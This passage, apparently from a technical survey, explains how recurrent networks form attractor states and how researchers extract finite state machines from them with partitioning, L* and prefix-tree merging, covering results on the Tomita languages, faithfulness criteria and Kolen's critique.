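| 1 | 0.0202 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.0035 | 0.0400 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.0798 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.1582 |

Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small error by the slope of the rule, which is 2(1 − h²). At 0.9575 the slope is 0.17, so the error shrinks about sixfold per step. At 0 the slope is 2, so the error doubles. After nine steps the second unit has reached 0.951 and is about to settle at the upper fixed point. The two outer points are *attractors*, meaning nearby values move towards them. The middle point separates the values that end up at one attractor from those that end up at the other.

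Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, analyze the general rule tanh(wh + b). It has three fixed points, the outer two stable, if w is large enough and b lies within a certain range. With b = 0, w must exceed 1. If w is 0.5, zero is the only fixed point, and a stored value of 0.96 falls to 0.45, 0.22 and 0.11 in three steps. Errors shrink here too, but so does the stored value. A unit that stores a bit has to shrink differences near each attractor and enlarge them somewhere between them.

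An input to the unit has the same effect as a change in b. With w = 2, both attractors remain under any constant input between about −0.53 and 0.53. An input of 0.3 only moves the lower attractor from −0.96 to −0.91. A single input of 3 takes the unit from −0.96 to 0.80 in one step, and without further input it then climbs to 0.96. The unit therefore stays near its current attractor under weak inputs, and its state records the sign of the last strong input.

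Three independent units of this kind would have 27 fixed points. Eight would be stable, and the others would be unstable in one, two or three directions. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found a similar arrangement in networks trained to store three bits. A numerical search located eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, with unstable points of all three types between them. When the researchers started the network near an unstable point, it moved to a nearby stable point.

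Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested stability by starting networks in one of the clusters, displacing the hidden vector with random noise and then feeding in symbols. The vectors converged on the centres of the correct clusters within a few steps, even when the noise had pushed some units outside the range from −1 to 1. The networks also kept 100% accuracy on strings of a million symbols, although they had trained on strings of at most 100. An ordinary LSTM started to fail at about 300,000 symbols on the task with odd runs, and much earlier on a task that required remembering the first symbol.

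### Designed attractor machines

Attractors can also run a machine that a designer has specified in advance. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) shows that a machine hand-built from sigmoid units, whose values lie between 0 and 1, stays in its states because the sigmoid has two stable fixed points. *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks* (Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues, 2022) starts from the Hopfield network, a memory model with N units that are each −1 or 1. It represents each state by a random pattern x and, for each pattern, adds the product x_i x_j to the weight between units i and j. When the network is in pattern x, the terms for x reproduce it, while the terms for the other patterns nearly cancel because random patterns agree in about half their units. Each stored pattern is therefore an attractor.

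This alone gives the network memory but no next-state function. To add transitions, Cotteret and colleagues give each input symbol its own random pattern s, and an arriving symbol silences the units where s is −1. Each transition also gets a weight term that compares the current hidden vector with the unit-by-unit product of s and x, the pattern of the state being left. When the network is in x and no symbol is present, agreements and disagreements cancel, so the term has no effect. When the symbol arrives, it silences the units that disagree, and the term pushes the network out of x and towards the next pattern. In any other state the comparison stays near zero, so the same symbol can have different effects in different states.

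If the symbol stayed on for several steps, the network might make several transitions. The design prevents this by adding an intermediate attractor for each transition and a second signal that completes the transition.

Cotteret and colleagues ran a machine with eight states and 16 transitions on a network of 10,000 units. It still worked when they reduced each weight to its sign and added noise twice the size of the weight, or when they set 98% of the weights to zero. This robustness requires many units. In their simulations, a network of N units could run machines with up to about 0.029N states and as many transitions, or about 35 units per state, far more than Minsky's construction needs. When few units were on in each pattern, the capacity grew almost in proportion to the square of N.

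### How hidden vectors merge during training

Attractors explain why a state lasts, but not why training gives many different histories the same state. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiment addresses this question, using no noise or penalty on weights. They started their network of ReLU units from small weights and trained it on every sequence of up to ten symbols, extracting a machine after each pass through the data. They treated two hidden vectors as one state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the vectors' typical spread.

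At first the machine had few states and arbitrary outputs, because small weights give similar hidden vectors for all inputs. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each input history. Such a tree amounts to a list of memorised answers, and it doesn't cover sequences longer than ten symbols. The branches began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero. Once enough had merged, every transition led to an existing state, and the machine was finite. Until then the error on longer sequences had hardly changed, but now it fell for all the tested lengths at once.

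Training can merge the hidden vectors of two histories that require the same output, because the output changes continuously with the hidden vector. Suppose the network already gives the right output after the first history. Moving the second history's vector towards the first's then moves its output towards the right one too, so gradient descent can reduce the error by bringing the two vectors together.

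It could also reduce the error in another way, by making the output less sensitive to the difference between the vectors. Van Rossem and Saxe derive which of the two wins. Take two histories with the same N continuations in the training data, and suppose that they require the same output after each. Let d be the distance between their hidden vectors and s the sensitivity of the later outputs to that distance, averaged over the continuations. Training shrinks both d and s, and in the simplified model the quantity

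A = d² − Ks²

stays constant, where K is N times the learning rate of the hidden vectors divided by that of the output maps. The two outputs agree as soon as either d or s reaches zero. If A is positive, s gets there first and the vectors stay √A apart. If A is negative, d gets there first and the vectors merge. With K = 1, d = 0.2 and s = 0.1, for instance, A is 0.03 and the vectors end up 0.17 apart. With s = 0.3, A is −0.05 and they merge.

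If even one continuation requires different outputs, the final distance is always above zero. In the model, two histories can therefore merge only if they require the same outputs for every continuation in the training data. This is the definition of a state, restricted to the continuations in the data. The experiment was consistent with this. Van Rossem and Saxe counted 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors that merged, and in every pair the two histories required the same outputs for all possible continuations. About half of all pairs of histories differ in parity, so indiscriminate merging would have produced tens of thousands of wrong pairs.

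For pairs that do agree, van Rossem and Saxe turn the condition that A is negative into a rough rule:

C < N × G^(n−m)

Here m is the length of the shorter history, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. G is the factor by which one application of the untrained recurrent map shrinks the distance between hidden vectors, and small initial weights make it less than 1. After m symbols, the initial distance has shrunk in proportion to G^m. The output's sensitivity to the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to G^n, because that difference passes through n more steps. A pair merges if its vectors start close together and its outputs are highly sensitive to the remaining difference.

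The shortest continuation in this data is the empty one, so n = 0 and the right-hand side is N/G^m. More data raises N and smaller initial weights lower G, and both favour merging. Longer histories also favour it, although they have fewer continuations in the data. A history of m symbols has 2^(11−m) − 1 continuations, so each added symbol roughly halves the number. The right-hand side therefore rises with m only if G is below about one half. G is well below that at the initial scale van Rossem and Saxe used, because a random layer of 100 units shrinks a typical difference at least tenfold.

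As the rule suggests, histories merged only when both exceeded a certain length. Short histories kept their own hidden vectors, which accounts for some of the redundant states in the final machine. Some long histories that agreed on all future outputs also failed to merge, possibly because their vectors never came close to each other. These extra states don't harm the outputs. The network needs only enough mergers to close the machine, not enough to minimize the number of states.

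When van Rossem and Saxe varied the initial weights and the amount of data, they found a sharp boundary. On one side the network kept the full tree and scored 50% on sequences of 100 symbols, which is chance. On the other side it scored 100%. All of these networks had fitted their training data, so a perfect training score does not show which kind of solution a network has found. (*The Automaton Underneath* (2026) reports a related failure in linear recurrent models, some of which learn the exact machine but lose accuracy on long inputs because of an additional input pathway.)

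A finite machine that is correct on short sequences can be correct on all of them. For parity, suppose the network can reach each state through a training sequence of at most nine symbols. Adding one more symbol gives another training sequence, on which the network is also correct. Every transition therefore changes the output as parity requires, and so does any chain of transitions. Van Rossem and Saxe instead require the data to contain all sequences no longer than the number of states in the task's own machine, which is two for parity. That requirement is too weak in general, because a learned machine with many redundant states can have transitions that no sequence of two symbols reaches.

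The basic model does not explain why the tree grows before the mergers, because in it the distance between two agreeing vectors only shrinks. The recurrent map acts once per symbol, so changing its weights moves the hidden vector of a long history more than that of a short one. In a version of the model that accounts for this difference, one vector moves faster than the other and the pair separates before it merges. In the experiment, too, this happened more often when the histories differed more in length. Van Rossem and Saxe also checked that the mergers did not simply reflect all the hidden vectors shrinking together, and found that the average distance between vectors rose throughout training.

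The model is much simpler than the network. It describes two hidden vectors at a time and assumes they are close together. It treats the vectors and the output maps as changing independently, although in a real network they share weights, and it leaves out noise, weight penalties and anything that involves the whole set of vectors at once. Because C is unknown, the rule predicts the direction of each factor's effect but not where the boundary lies. The rule also does not show that errors stay small over thousands of steps; the evidence for that is the network's success on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour with tanh units and on randomly generated machines of up to seven states, so the effect is not specific to parity or to ReLU. They caution that a finite machine may be an incomplete description of networks that learn from more complex or continuous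 data.

### Random switching between states

A *hidden Markov model* moves at random between hidden states, with fixed probabilities, and at each step emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the current state. The simplest one studied in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) has two states and switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step. One state emits symbol 1 in 99% of its steps, and the other emits symbol 3 at the same rate.

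Torre and colleagues trained recurrent networks with ReLU units to imitate such models. The networks received only fresh random noise at each step. Training compared whole batches of their output sequences with batches from the model, since no single sequence was the right answer. The trained networks settled at a single fixed point when they received no noise. Noise made the hidden vector travel around a closed loop, always in the same direction, and noise with higher variance made the loop larger. The networks therefore did not use an obvious solution, which would be to have one attractor per hidden state and let noise occasionally knock the network from one to another.

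The loop has slow and fast regions. In the slow regions, the hidden vector stays for more than eight steps on average before the most likely output changes, and its path depends heavily on the noise. Each slow region borders a "kick-zone", where small differences begin to grow. Past the kick-zone, the hidden vector moves to the other slow region within about two steps, in nearly the same way whatever the noise.

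In the two-state network, two groups of three units trigger these moves. While the network is in a slow region, their weighted sums are well below zero, so the ReLU function keeps them off. Larger groups of units, about 70 in all, accumulate the noise and bring the weighted sums closer to zero. When the noise pushes a sum above zero, the three units switch on, excite each other and suppress the opposing group. To test this account, Torre and colleagues silenced the trigger units or cut off the noise that reached them through the larger groups. In both cases, the network stayed in its slow region. When they doubled the activity of the trigger units, the network overshot the other region. Doing the same things to other units did not disrupt the switching.

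The slow regions look like discrete states but satisfy the definition only approximately. A network close to the kick-zone is more likely to switch in the next few steps than one that has just arrived in the region, so two histories that lead to the same region can differ in their future outputs. In a true hidden Markov model, the chance of switching does not depend on how long the model has been in its state. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, and their four measures of fit do not directly compare the distributions of time spent in a state before switching. The number of slow regions also need not match the number of hidden states. For models with up to five hidden states arranged in a chain, the networks added no slow regions along the loop and produced the intermediate output probabilities by reading out the same loop at a different angle.

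### Networks that store continuous quantities

Other tasks require tracking a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a running total of evidence. According to Torre and colleagues, networks trained to judge motion or to classify the sentiment of a text add up their inputs along a *line attractor*. This is a line of fixed points that attracts hidden vectors from the side but does not move them along its length. The simplest update rule along the line is h_t = h_{t−1} + x_t, whose slope is exactly 1. An error along the line neither shrinks nor grows, because the network cannot distinguish it from evidence.

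Counting on a continuous scale has a similar weakness. Dave and colleagues trained LSTMs on counting tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols and found that the learned counters tended to collapse when tested on strings of up to 500. One reason is that the LSTM's output passes the cell's value through tanh. If the cell adds 1 per symbol, counts of 10 and 11 both become exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the output layer cannot distinguish them even though the cell's values still differ.

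A network's outputs alone may not show whether it has separate attractors or a continuous line of them. The hand-written parity network, for example, gives the outputs of a two-state machine, but it has a line attractor while it reads zeros, because every hidden vector (s, 0) with s ≥ 0 is then a fixed point. Displacing the hidden vector distinguishes the two cases. In the networks of Oliva and Lago-Fernández, a displaced vector returned to its cluster, whereas in the parity network the displacement would remain.

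Such a test has to run long enough. If the slope is 0.99, 90% of an error remains after ten steps, and this slow decay is easily mistaken for a line attractor, but only 0.004% remains after a thousand. The test should also use the inputs the network normally receives, including any noise. For the networks of Torre and colleagues, a search for fixed points without noise would have found a single attractor and missed the switching.

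## Extracting a state machine from a network and checking that it is faithful

Extraction builds a finite state machine that describes a trained network. The main methods divide the space of hidden vectors, query the network with chosen strings, or merge the branches of a tree of examples. The hand-written parity network is small enough to show each method in full. It reaches only the hidden vectors (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). It *accepts* a string if its last output is 1 and *rejects* it otherwise, so it accepts exactly the strings with an odd number of ones. Computer scientists call a set of strings a *language*.

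### Dividing the space of hidden vectors

The researcher runs the network on many strings and stores the hidden vector after every symbol, then divides the space of vectors into cells and treats each cell as a state. For each cell and input symbol, the transition goes to the cell that contains the next vector. The network's outputs determine which states accept, and a minimization algorithm then merges equivalent states.

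A grid that divides each unit's range at 0.5 puts each of the parity network's three vectors in its own cell. The recorded transitions give a three-state machine, which minimization reduces to two states, *even* and *odd*.

Clustering can go wrong even on this network. The k-means algorithm picks k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. On long random inputs, half of the vectors are (0, 0) and a quarter each are (0, 1) and (1, 0). With k = 2, the correct grouping puts the two odd vectors together, for an average squared distance of 0.25. Grouping (0, 0) with either odd vector lowers this to 0.17, so minimising the distance produces a cluster that mixes even and odd.

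A majority vote within each cluster then sets the outputs and transitions. If (0, 0) shares a cluster with (0, 1), the resulting machine rejects every string. If (0, 0) shares a cluster with (1, 0), the machine accepts the strings that end in an odd-length run of ones. The two clusterings are equally good by the k-means criterion, and both machines are wrong, although the network makes no mistakes.

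With k = 3, the problem disappears. In practice, researchers choose more clusters than they expect to need, then use minimization to merge the redundant states. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) used 20 clusters as a baseline for languages that need at most five states.

Another remedy is to split cells by the network's behavior rather than by the position of its vectors. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici's *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* uses an algorithm called CrySSMEx, which starts with a single cell. It splits a cell whenever its vectors differ in their output or in the cell they go to next, and it merges cells that behave the same under every observed continuation. On the parity network, the first split separates (0, 0) from the two odd vectors because their outputs differ. Every transition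 is then determined, and the algorithm stops with the correct two states.

### Querying the network with L*

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a machine from two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the algorithm submits a string and learns whether the target accepts it. In an *equivalence query*, it submits a candidate machine and receives either a confirmation or a *counterexample*, a string on which the candidate and the target differ. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted the algorithm to recurrent networks.

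L* records the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. An entry is 1 if the target accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state, which is Nerode's definition restricted to the suffixes tried so far.

For parity, L* begins with the empty prefix and the empty suffix, which together form the empty string, and the network rejects it. The network also rejects 0, so 0 has the same row as the empty string. It accepts 1, which gives a new row and therefore a new state. It accepts 10 and rejects 11, and both of those rows already exist. After these five membership queries, L* has the two-state parity machine, and no counterexample exists.

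The machine that accepts when the number of ones is a multiple of three does need a counterexample. With only the empty suffix, the prefixes 1 and 11 have the same row, so L* proposes a two-state machine that rejects everything after the first 1. The counterexample is 111. L* adds its prefixes to the table and finds that 1 and 11 behave differently after one more 1, so it adds the suffix 1 as a column:

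| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

The three rows now differ, and the next candidate has the correct three states.

We can answer any membership query by running the network, but we have no exact way to answer equivalence queries. Whether a network and a finite state machine agree on all strings is undecidable in general, as Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026) note in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*. The bound for finite-precision networks is far too large to help. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav therefore partition the network's hidden vectors to build a second, rough description of it, and compare L*'s candidate machine with that description. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) explain in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* that a disagreement leads either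 to a counterexample for L* or to a finer partition.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues keep this scheme but use a cheaper way to split cells. They start with the whole space as one cell and go through the strings in order. When the candidate and the partition disagree about a string, they run the network on it. If the candidate is wrong, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the partition is wrong, they take two hidden vectors h₁ and h₂ that should not share a cell and separate them with the hyperplane

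z · h + b = 0, where z = h₂ − h₁ and b = −z · (h₁ + h₂)/2

This is the flat surface halfway between the two vectors, at right angles to the line joining them. For (0, 0) and (0, 1), it is the line where the second unit equals 0.5.

### Merging a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis start from a machine that has memorized a list of strings. They run the network on a sample, create one state for every prefix of every string, and store with each state the network's decision and its hidden vector. The result is a tree with no loops, so it cannot say anything correct about longer strings except by luck. They then merge two states when both of these conditions hold:

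- The network accepts both prefixes or rejects both.
- The cosine of the angle between the two hidden vectors exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance.

The merged state inherits the transitions of both, which creates loops. Minimization then removes any remaining redundancy.

For the sample 0, 11, 100 and 101 from the parity network, the tree has seven states, including one for the empty prefix. This example compares vectors by ordinary distance because (0, 0) has no angle. The empty prefix, 0, 11 and 101 all have the vector (0, 0) and merge into one state. The prefixes 10 and 100 share (1, 0) and merge into a second state, and 1 alone has (0, 1). These three states have a transition for every symbol, so the machine built from four short strings can process strings of any length. Minimization then merges the two odd states, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

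The first condition also prevents the k-means error, because it stops even vectors from merging with odd ones. But it only compares current outputs. In the multiples-of-three machine, 1 and 11 have the same output now but can lead to different outputs after further input. Only the distance between their hidden vectors keeps them apart, so they merge if κ is too large.

Merrill and Tsilivis derive a safe value of κ for a network whose units are nearly saturated. If two corners of a d-dimensional cube differ in a single unit, their cosine is 1 − 2/d. With 100 units this is 0.98, so κ = 0.01, the value in most of their experiments, keeps the two corners separate.

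### Results on the Tomita languages

Most extraction methods have faced the same test, seven languages that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. Their machines are all small:

| Language | Strings it contains | States in the minimal machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only a's | 2 |
| 2 | ab repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of a's followed by an odd run of b's | 5 |
| 4 | no aaa | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of a's and an even number of b's | 4 |
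| 6 | numbers of a's and b's that differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | b's, then a's, then b's, then a's (any run may be empty) | 5 |

These counts include a state for strings that cannot be extended into any string in the language. Merrill and Tsilivis omit that state, so their counts are one lower for languages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7.

They trained simple tanh networks with 100 units on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols per language. They built each tree from 300 strings of ten symbols and compared the extracted machine with the network on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. Over five samples per language, merging found the correct machine every time for languages 1 to 6 and three times for language 7, where average agreement was 99.62%. The k-means baseline did equally well on the first six languages but scored 57.35% on the seventh, where its machine shrank to a single state.

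The extracted machine depended heavily on the tolerance κ. On language 2, κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the machine accepted only the empty string. Setting κ = 0.01 gave a correct machine with many redundant states, which minimization removed.

Merrill and Tsilivis also found that extraction became easier when training continued after the network had stopped making errors. All their networks reached 100% accuracy on strings of 200 symbols within one or two epochs (passes through the training data), and training continued for about 20 more. On language 6, the networks at epochs 2 and 20 were equally accurate, but extracting the correct machine from the later one took far fewer strings. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging, but before minimization, tended to fall with further training, though it sometimes rose sharply.

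They call this *implicit merging* and speculate that it happens because growing weights saturate the units. Since the networks' accuracy was already perfect, the later training probably brought together vectors that already had the same future outputs. In van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiment, by contrast, mergers made the network correct on long strings. Both results concern redundant copies of states, so neither shows that longer training reduces the number of states a task needs.

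Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested their version of L* on the Tomita languages and 20 other simple languages, using one 16-unit LSTM and one 16-unit GRU per language. They stopped each extraction after ten seconds and compared the machine's outputs with the network's on all strings of up to 15 symbols, or up to ten for languages with three-symbol alphabets. Agreement was complete, to two decimal places, for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs.

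The results are more informative because several of these networks had not learned their language. On language 5, both networks accepted every string they should have, but half of the strings they accepted were not in the language. The extracted four-state machines were faithful to the networks and reproduced these errors.

On language 2, the networks most likely reject the empty string, which was not in the training data. The language has eight strings of at most 15 symbols, and the reported score fits a network that rejects exactly one of them and makes no other mistake. The extracted machine has four states, the number required for "ab repeated at least once", instead of three. Wickramasinghe and colleagues suspected from the F1 score alone that this LSTM had failed to capture the language.

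An extracted machine can also be more accurate than its network. For the language of strings that contain 00, the machine extracted from one GRU classified 99% of strings correctly but agreed with the GRU on only 95%. L* tries small machines first, so it can miss a network's irregular errors and return something close to the rule the network was supposed to learn. A simple extracted machine is therefore not evidence that the network has no faults.

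The worst result came from the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. Its minimal machine needs 32 states, one for each combination of the last five symbols. The LSTM was 99% accurate, but the machine extracted from it had 28 states and agreed with the LSTM on only 68% of strings. The task is easy for a network of 16 units because it can store the last five symbols as five bits and shift them when a new symbol arrives, but it is hard for L*, which has to find all 32 combinations separately.

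### Four grades of faithfulness

"Faithful" often means no more than that the machine and the network give the same outputs on a test set. Stronger claims need stronger conditions:

- *Test agreement*: the outputs match on a given set of strings.
- *Full agreement*: the outputs match on every possible string.
- *Transition agreement*: a fixed rule assigns a machine state to each hidden vector, and this assignment stays correct at every step. If φ is the rule and δ the machine's next-state function, then φ(f(h, x)) = δ(φ(h), x) for every hidden vector h that the network reaches and every symbol x.
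- *Causal agreement*: if someone changes the part of the hidden vector from which φ reads the state, the network continues as the machine would from the new state.

A machine can pass every output test and still fail transition agreement. For example, suppose a four-state machine stores the parity and the last symbol, but outputs only the parity. Its output matches the hand-written network's on every string. After 11 the machine is in the state "even, last symbol 1", and after 110 it is in "even, last symbol 0". The network's vector is (0, 0) after both strings. No rule φ can assign two different states to one vector, so the machine includes a memory that the network doesn't have.

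This failure cannot happen with a minimal machine. If the machine's outputs match the network's on every string, each vector the network reaches has the same future outputs as exactly one state of the machine, and labelling each vector with that state guarantees that the transitions agree. Checking transitions therefore adds information only when φ is defined another way, such as by clustering, or when nobody has shown that the outputs match on every string.

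The latter is the usual situation. Some of van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks fitted all their short training strings but scored at chance on strings of 100 symbols. The two-state parity machine agrees with such a network on every training string. However, the strings 1 and 100 lead to the same state in the machine, while the network keeps separate vectors for them.

Causal agreement can fail even when transition agreement holds. Suppose we add a second pair of units to the parity network, give it the same update rule as the first pair, and leave it disconnected from the output. A rule φ that reads parity from the second pair gives the correct state after every symbol of every string. If we patch the second pair with values from a string of the opposite parity, the state given by φ changes but the outputs don't, because the network doesn't use the second pair to compute them.

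### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1994) argues that a finite state machine extracted from a continuous system may describe the observer's choices more than the system. He is responding to early methods such as the one in Watrous and Kuhn's *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. He starts from the standard definition of a state and points out that nearby vectors grouped into one cell may not produce the same future outputs.

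One of his examples is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Each step doubles the small difference between two nearby numbers. If we divide the range into equal cells, the numbers in one cell spread over twice its width and reach at least two cells. The extracted machine then has more than one possible next state where the real system has one. Smaller cells don't help, because the numbers in them also spread over twice the cell's width.

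Kolen showed the same behaviour in a network with three tanh units and no input. He started it from 1,000 points within a radius of 0.01. After seven steps the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region in which the network moves. A cell of that size cannot count as one state, because the points in it soon produce different outputs.

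His other argument concerns how the observer measures the system. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, consider an observer who looks at a white dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. For a given speed, runs of r and runs of l differ in length by at most one. Together, the sequences from wheels of all speeds form a language that no finite state machine recognizes, because a machine would have to compare the lengths of two runs, however long they are. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a language that requires a still more powerful class of machine. Kolen and Pollack conclude that neither the number of states nor the class of machine is a property of the physical system.

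The wheel argument is weaker for a network that accepts or rejects strings, because its output layer fixes what counts as an output, and the minimal machine for those outputs doesn't depend on anyone's partition. If the network produces probabilities instead, the observer chooses how to sort them into categories.

The argument from doubling differences does not depend on the outputs chosen, and it applies to any network that enlarges small differences within a cell. Whether a trained network does this has to be tested. The networks of Oliva and Lago-Fernández returned to their clusters after a disturbance, whereas Kolen's network enlarges small differences. Kolen also mentions researchers who replaced a network's continuous units with step functions to make its states discrete by construction, an idea later used in quantized bottlenecks for game-playing agents. He accepts that extraction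 is harmless if one only wants a state machine and discards the network afterwards.

### How far the replies reach

Repeating the extraction with finer cells tests whether the original partition created the machine. If the minimized machine stays the same, the partition probably did not create it. Kolen's doubling rule fails this test at every cell size. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the network may still enlarge differences between states in parts of the space that the sampled strings never reached.

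An extracted machine can be proved faithful if its states are regions of the network's state space that meet two conditions. Each input symbol must take all points in a region to the same next region, and all points in a region must give the same output. The machine then agrees with the network on every input sequence, because the same argument applies at every step. For example, the single unit tanh(2h) without input maps the interval from 0.9 to 1 into the interval from 0.947 to 0.964, so the interval passes the check. For a network with 100 units, the check requires bounds on all units at once, and loose bounds may fail to confirm a correct machine.

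A search for counterexamples needs no assumptions about regions, but it covers only the strings tested. If the machine and the network agree on 1,000 random strings, we can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about 0.3% of strings drawn the same way. We learn little from this about rare or longer strings. For example, rounding drift makes the hand-written parity network fail after about 500 symbols, and neither a search of all strings up to 15 symbols nor a random test up to 50 would detect the failure.

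A successful search also gives the clearest refutation, because a single counterexample proves the machine wrong. The most informative strings to try are long ones and those that bring the hidden vector close to the edge of a cell.

Intervening on the network tests whether it uses the states that the machine assigns to it, which comparing outputs cannot show. Replacing the whole hidden vector after one string with the vector from another proves very little, because the vector holds everything the network remembers, so the network must continue exactly as it would have after the other string. A more demanding test replaces only the units or directions that supposedly store the state, or moves the vector to the centre of another cell. Torre and colleagues did something similar when they silenced the small groups of units that trigger switching. But such a test covers only the vectors and continuations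 tried, and it may push the network into conditions that never arise in normal use, so it cannot establish full agreement either.

### Natural language and large networks

Exact extraction depends on having few states and few symbols. L* needs at least one membership query for every combination of a state, a symbol and a suffix. With 1,000 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word pieces, each suffix, which is one column of its table, takes at least 50 million queries. The network's behavior may also not match any finite state machine, since recurrent networks can learn languages that no such machine can recognize, as Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States*.

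Jacobsson and colleagues applied CrySSMEx to a network trained on an artificial fragment of English with 30 words. The network had 1,000 recurrent units with fixed random weights, and training adjusted only the layers after them. They ran it on 200 sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman" and reduced its output to the class of the word it predicted as most likely: noun, singular verb, plural verb, "that" or end of sentence. Kolen had objected to this kind of free choice of outputs.

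CrySSMEx produced a series of increasingly detailed machines. The first useful one had five states, one per output class. After a noun and "that", it could go to either the singular or the plural verb state, because it had not stored whether the noun was singular or plural. After "woman", it sometimes predicted the end of the sentence where that was ungrammatical, an error the network never made. It also allowed relative clauses to continue without end, although every test sentence had only one. The next machine had seven states. A reader can choose between a simple machine and an accurate one from such a series, but the loops in the simple machines are not evidence of how the network behaves on longer sentences.

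When the outputs are probabilities, a *weighted automaton* may fit better. It carries a list of numbers instead of a single state. Each symbol multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, and a weighted sum of the final list gives the output:

f(w) = αᵀ A_{w₁} A_{w₂} … A_{wₙ} β

Here α is the starting list, A_{wᵢ} is the matrix for the i-th symbol and β holds the weights of the final sum.

For the faulty sensor that flips each symbol with probability 0.1, no finite state machine can output the exact probability of even parity, but a weighted automaton can do so with only two numbers. Both start at 1. The first never changes, while each 0 multiplies the second by 0.8 and each 1 multiplies it by −0.8. The output is half their sum. After the input 11, the numbers are 1 and 0.64, so the output is 0.82, the exact probability.

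To extract such an automaton, one fills in a table like that of L*, but with the network's numerical outputs as entries. This table is called a *Hankel matrix*. Its rank is the length of the shortest list that can reproduce the outputs, which is 2 for the sensor. For a real network the rank may be very large or infinite, so the usual method is to keep only the largest components of the matrix's singular value decomposition. This gives an approximate automaton whose size depends on how much error one accepts.

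However, the list does not sort histories into a limited number of classes. In the sensor example, it takes a new value after every symbol. A weighted automaton that is usually said to have two "states" is therefore a small continuous system, and it can be as hard to interpret as a small recurrent network.

In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (2025), Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud propose combining this method with L*. Counterexamples would add rows and columns to the Hankel matrix, and a partition of the hidden vectors would replace the equivalence query, with a tolerance for small differences in output. They report no experiments. They cite earlier work that clustered the hidden vectors of networks trained on natural language to extract weighted automata. They describe these clustering methods as more scalable but potentially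 less precise than exact learning.

Inputs that are real numbers rather than symbols require a similar compromise. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends prefix-tree merging to machines whose transitions respond to intervals of numbers. On number-based versions of the Tomita languages, the networks were 96% to 100% accurate, but the extracted machines agreed with the networks on only 63% to 99% of sequences. In six of the seven languages, most disagreements were sequences that the network accepted and the machine rejected. Slimi and colleagues attribute such errors to too small a sample; they used 1,000 sequences per language.

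Transformers raise a different problem because they process a whole string at once and need not carry a hidden vector from one symbol to the next. Zhang and colleagues run a transformer on each prefix separately, take one vector from its last layer each time, treat these vectors as the successive hidden states of a recurrent network, and then apply L*. They describe the resulting state transitions as a simulation rather than a true account of how the transformer works. Their machine can match the transformer's outputs, but the transformer does not compute each vector from the previous one.

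## When the code and its rules can be read

An extracted machine can agree with its network on every string and still be hard to understand, for example if it is a table of a thousand numbered states. When researchers call a network's states interpretable, they can mean at least three things:

- *Nameable states*: each state has a meaning that people can put into words, such as "the carry bit is 1".
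- *Readable units*: a single unit, or a single direction in the space of hidden vectors, carries each part of that meaning.
- *A short rule*: the next-state function is short when written in terms of those units or directions.

A counter modulo 2^20 can have states that are easy to name even when its units are unreadable and its rule is long. Each state can be named by its remainder. Suppose each remainder gets a different 20-bit string at random. Each bit is then on for an arbitrary half of the remainders and means nothing by itself. Each time a one arrives, the counter moves to the next string in an arbitrary cycle. There are (2^20 − 1)! possible cycles, so writing down a typical one takes about 19 million bits, whereas the rules of an ordinary binary counter fit on 20 short lines. "Add one" still describes the scrambled counter correctly, but applying it to the bits requires a table that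 translates about a million strings into remainders.

The names of states are often easier to find than the units that store them or the rules for changing between them. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) describes state machines for controlling robots, in which each state is a phase of a task, such as reach, grasp or align. A person can tell from these names what the robot is doing, but not which units store the phase or what makes it change.

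### From trained weights to a program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method for training a recurrent network on a task and turning it into a Python program without human inspection.

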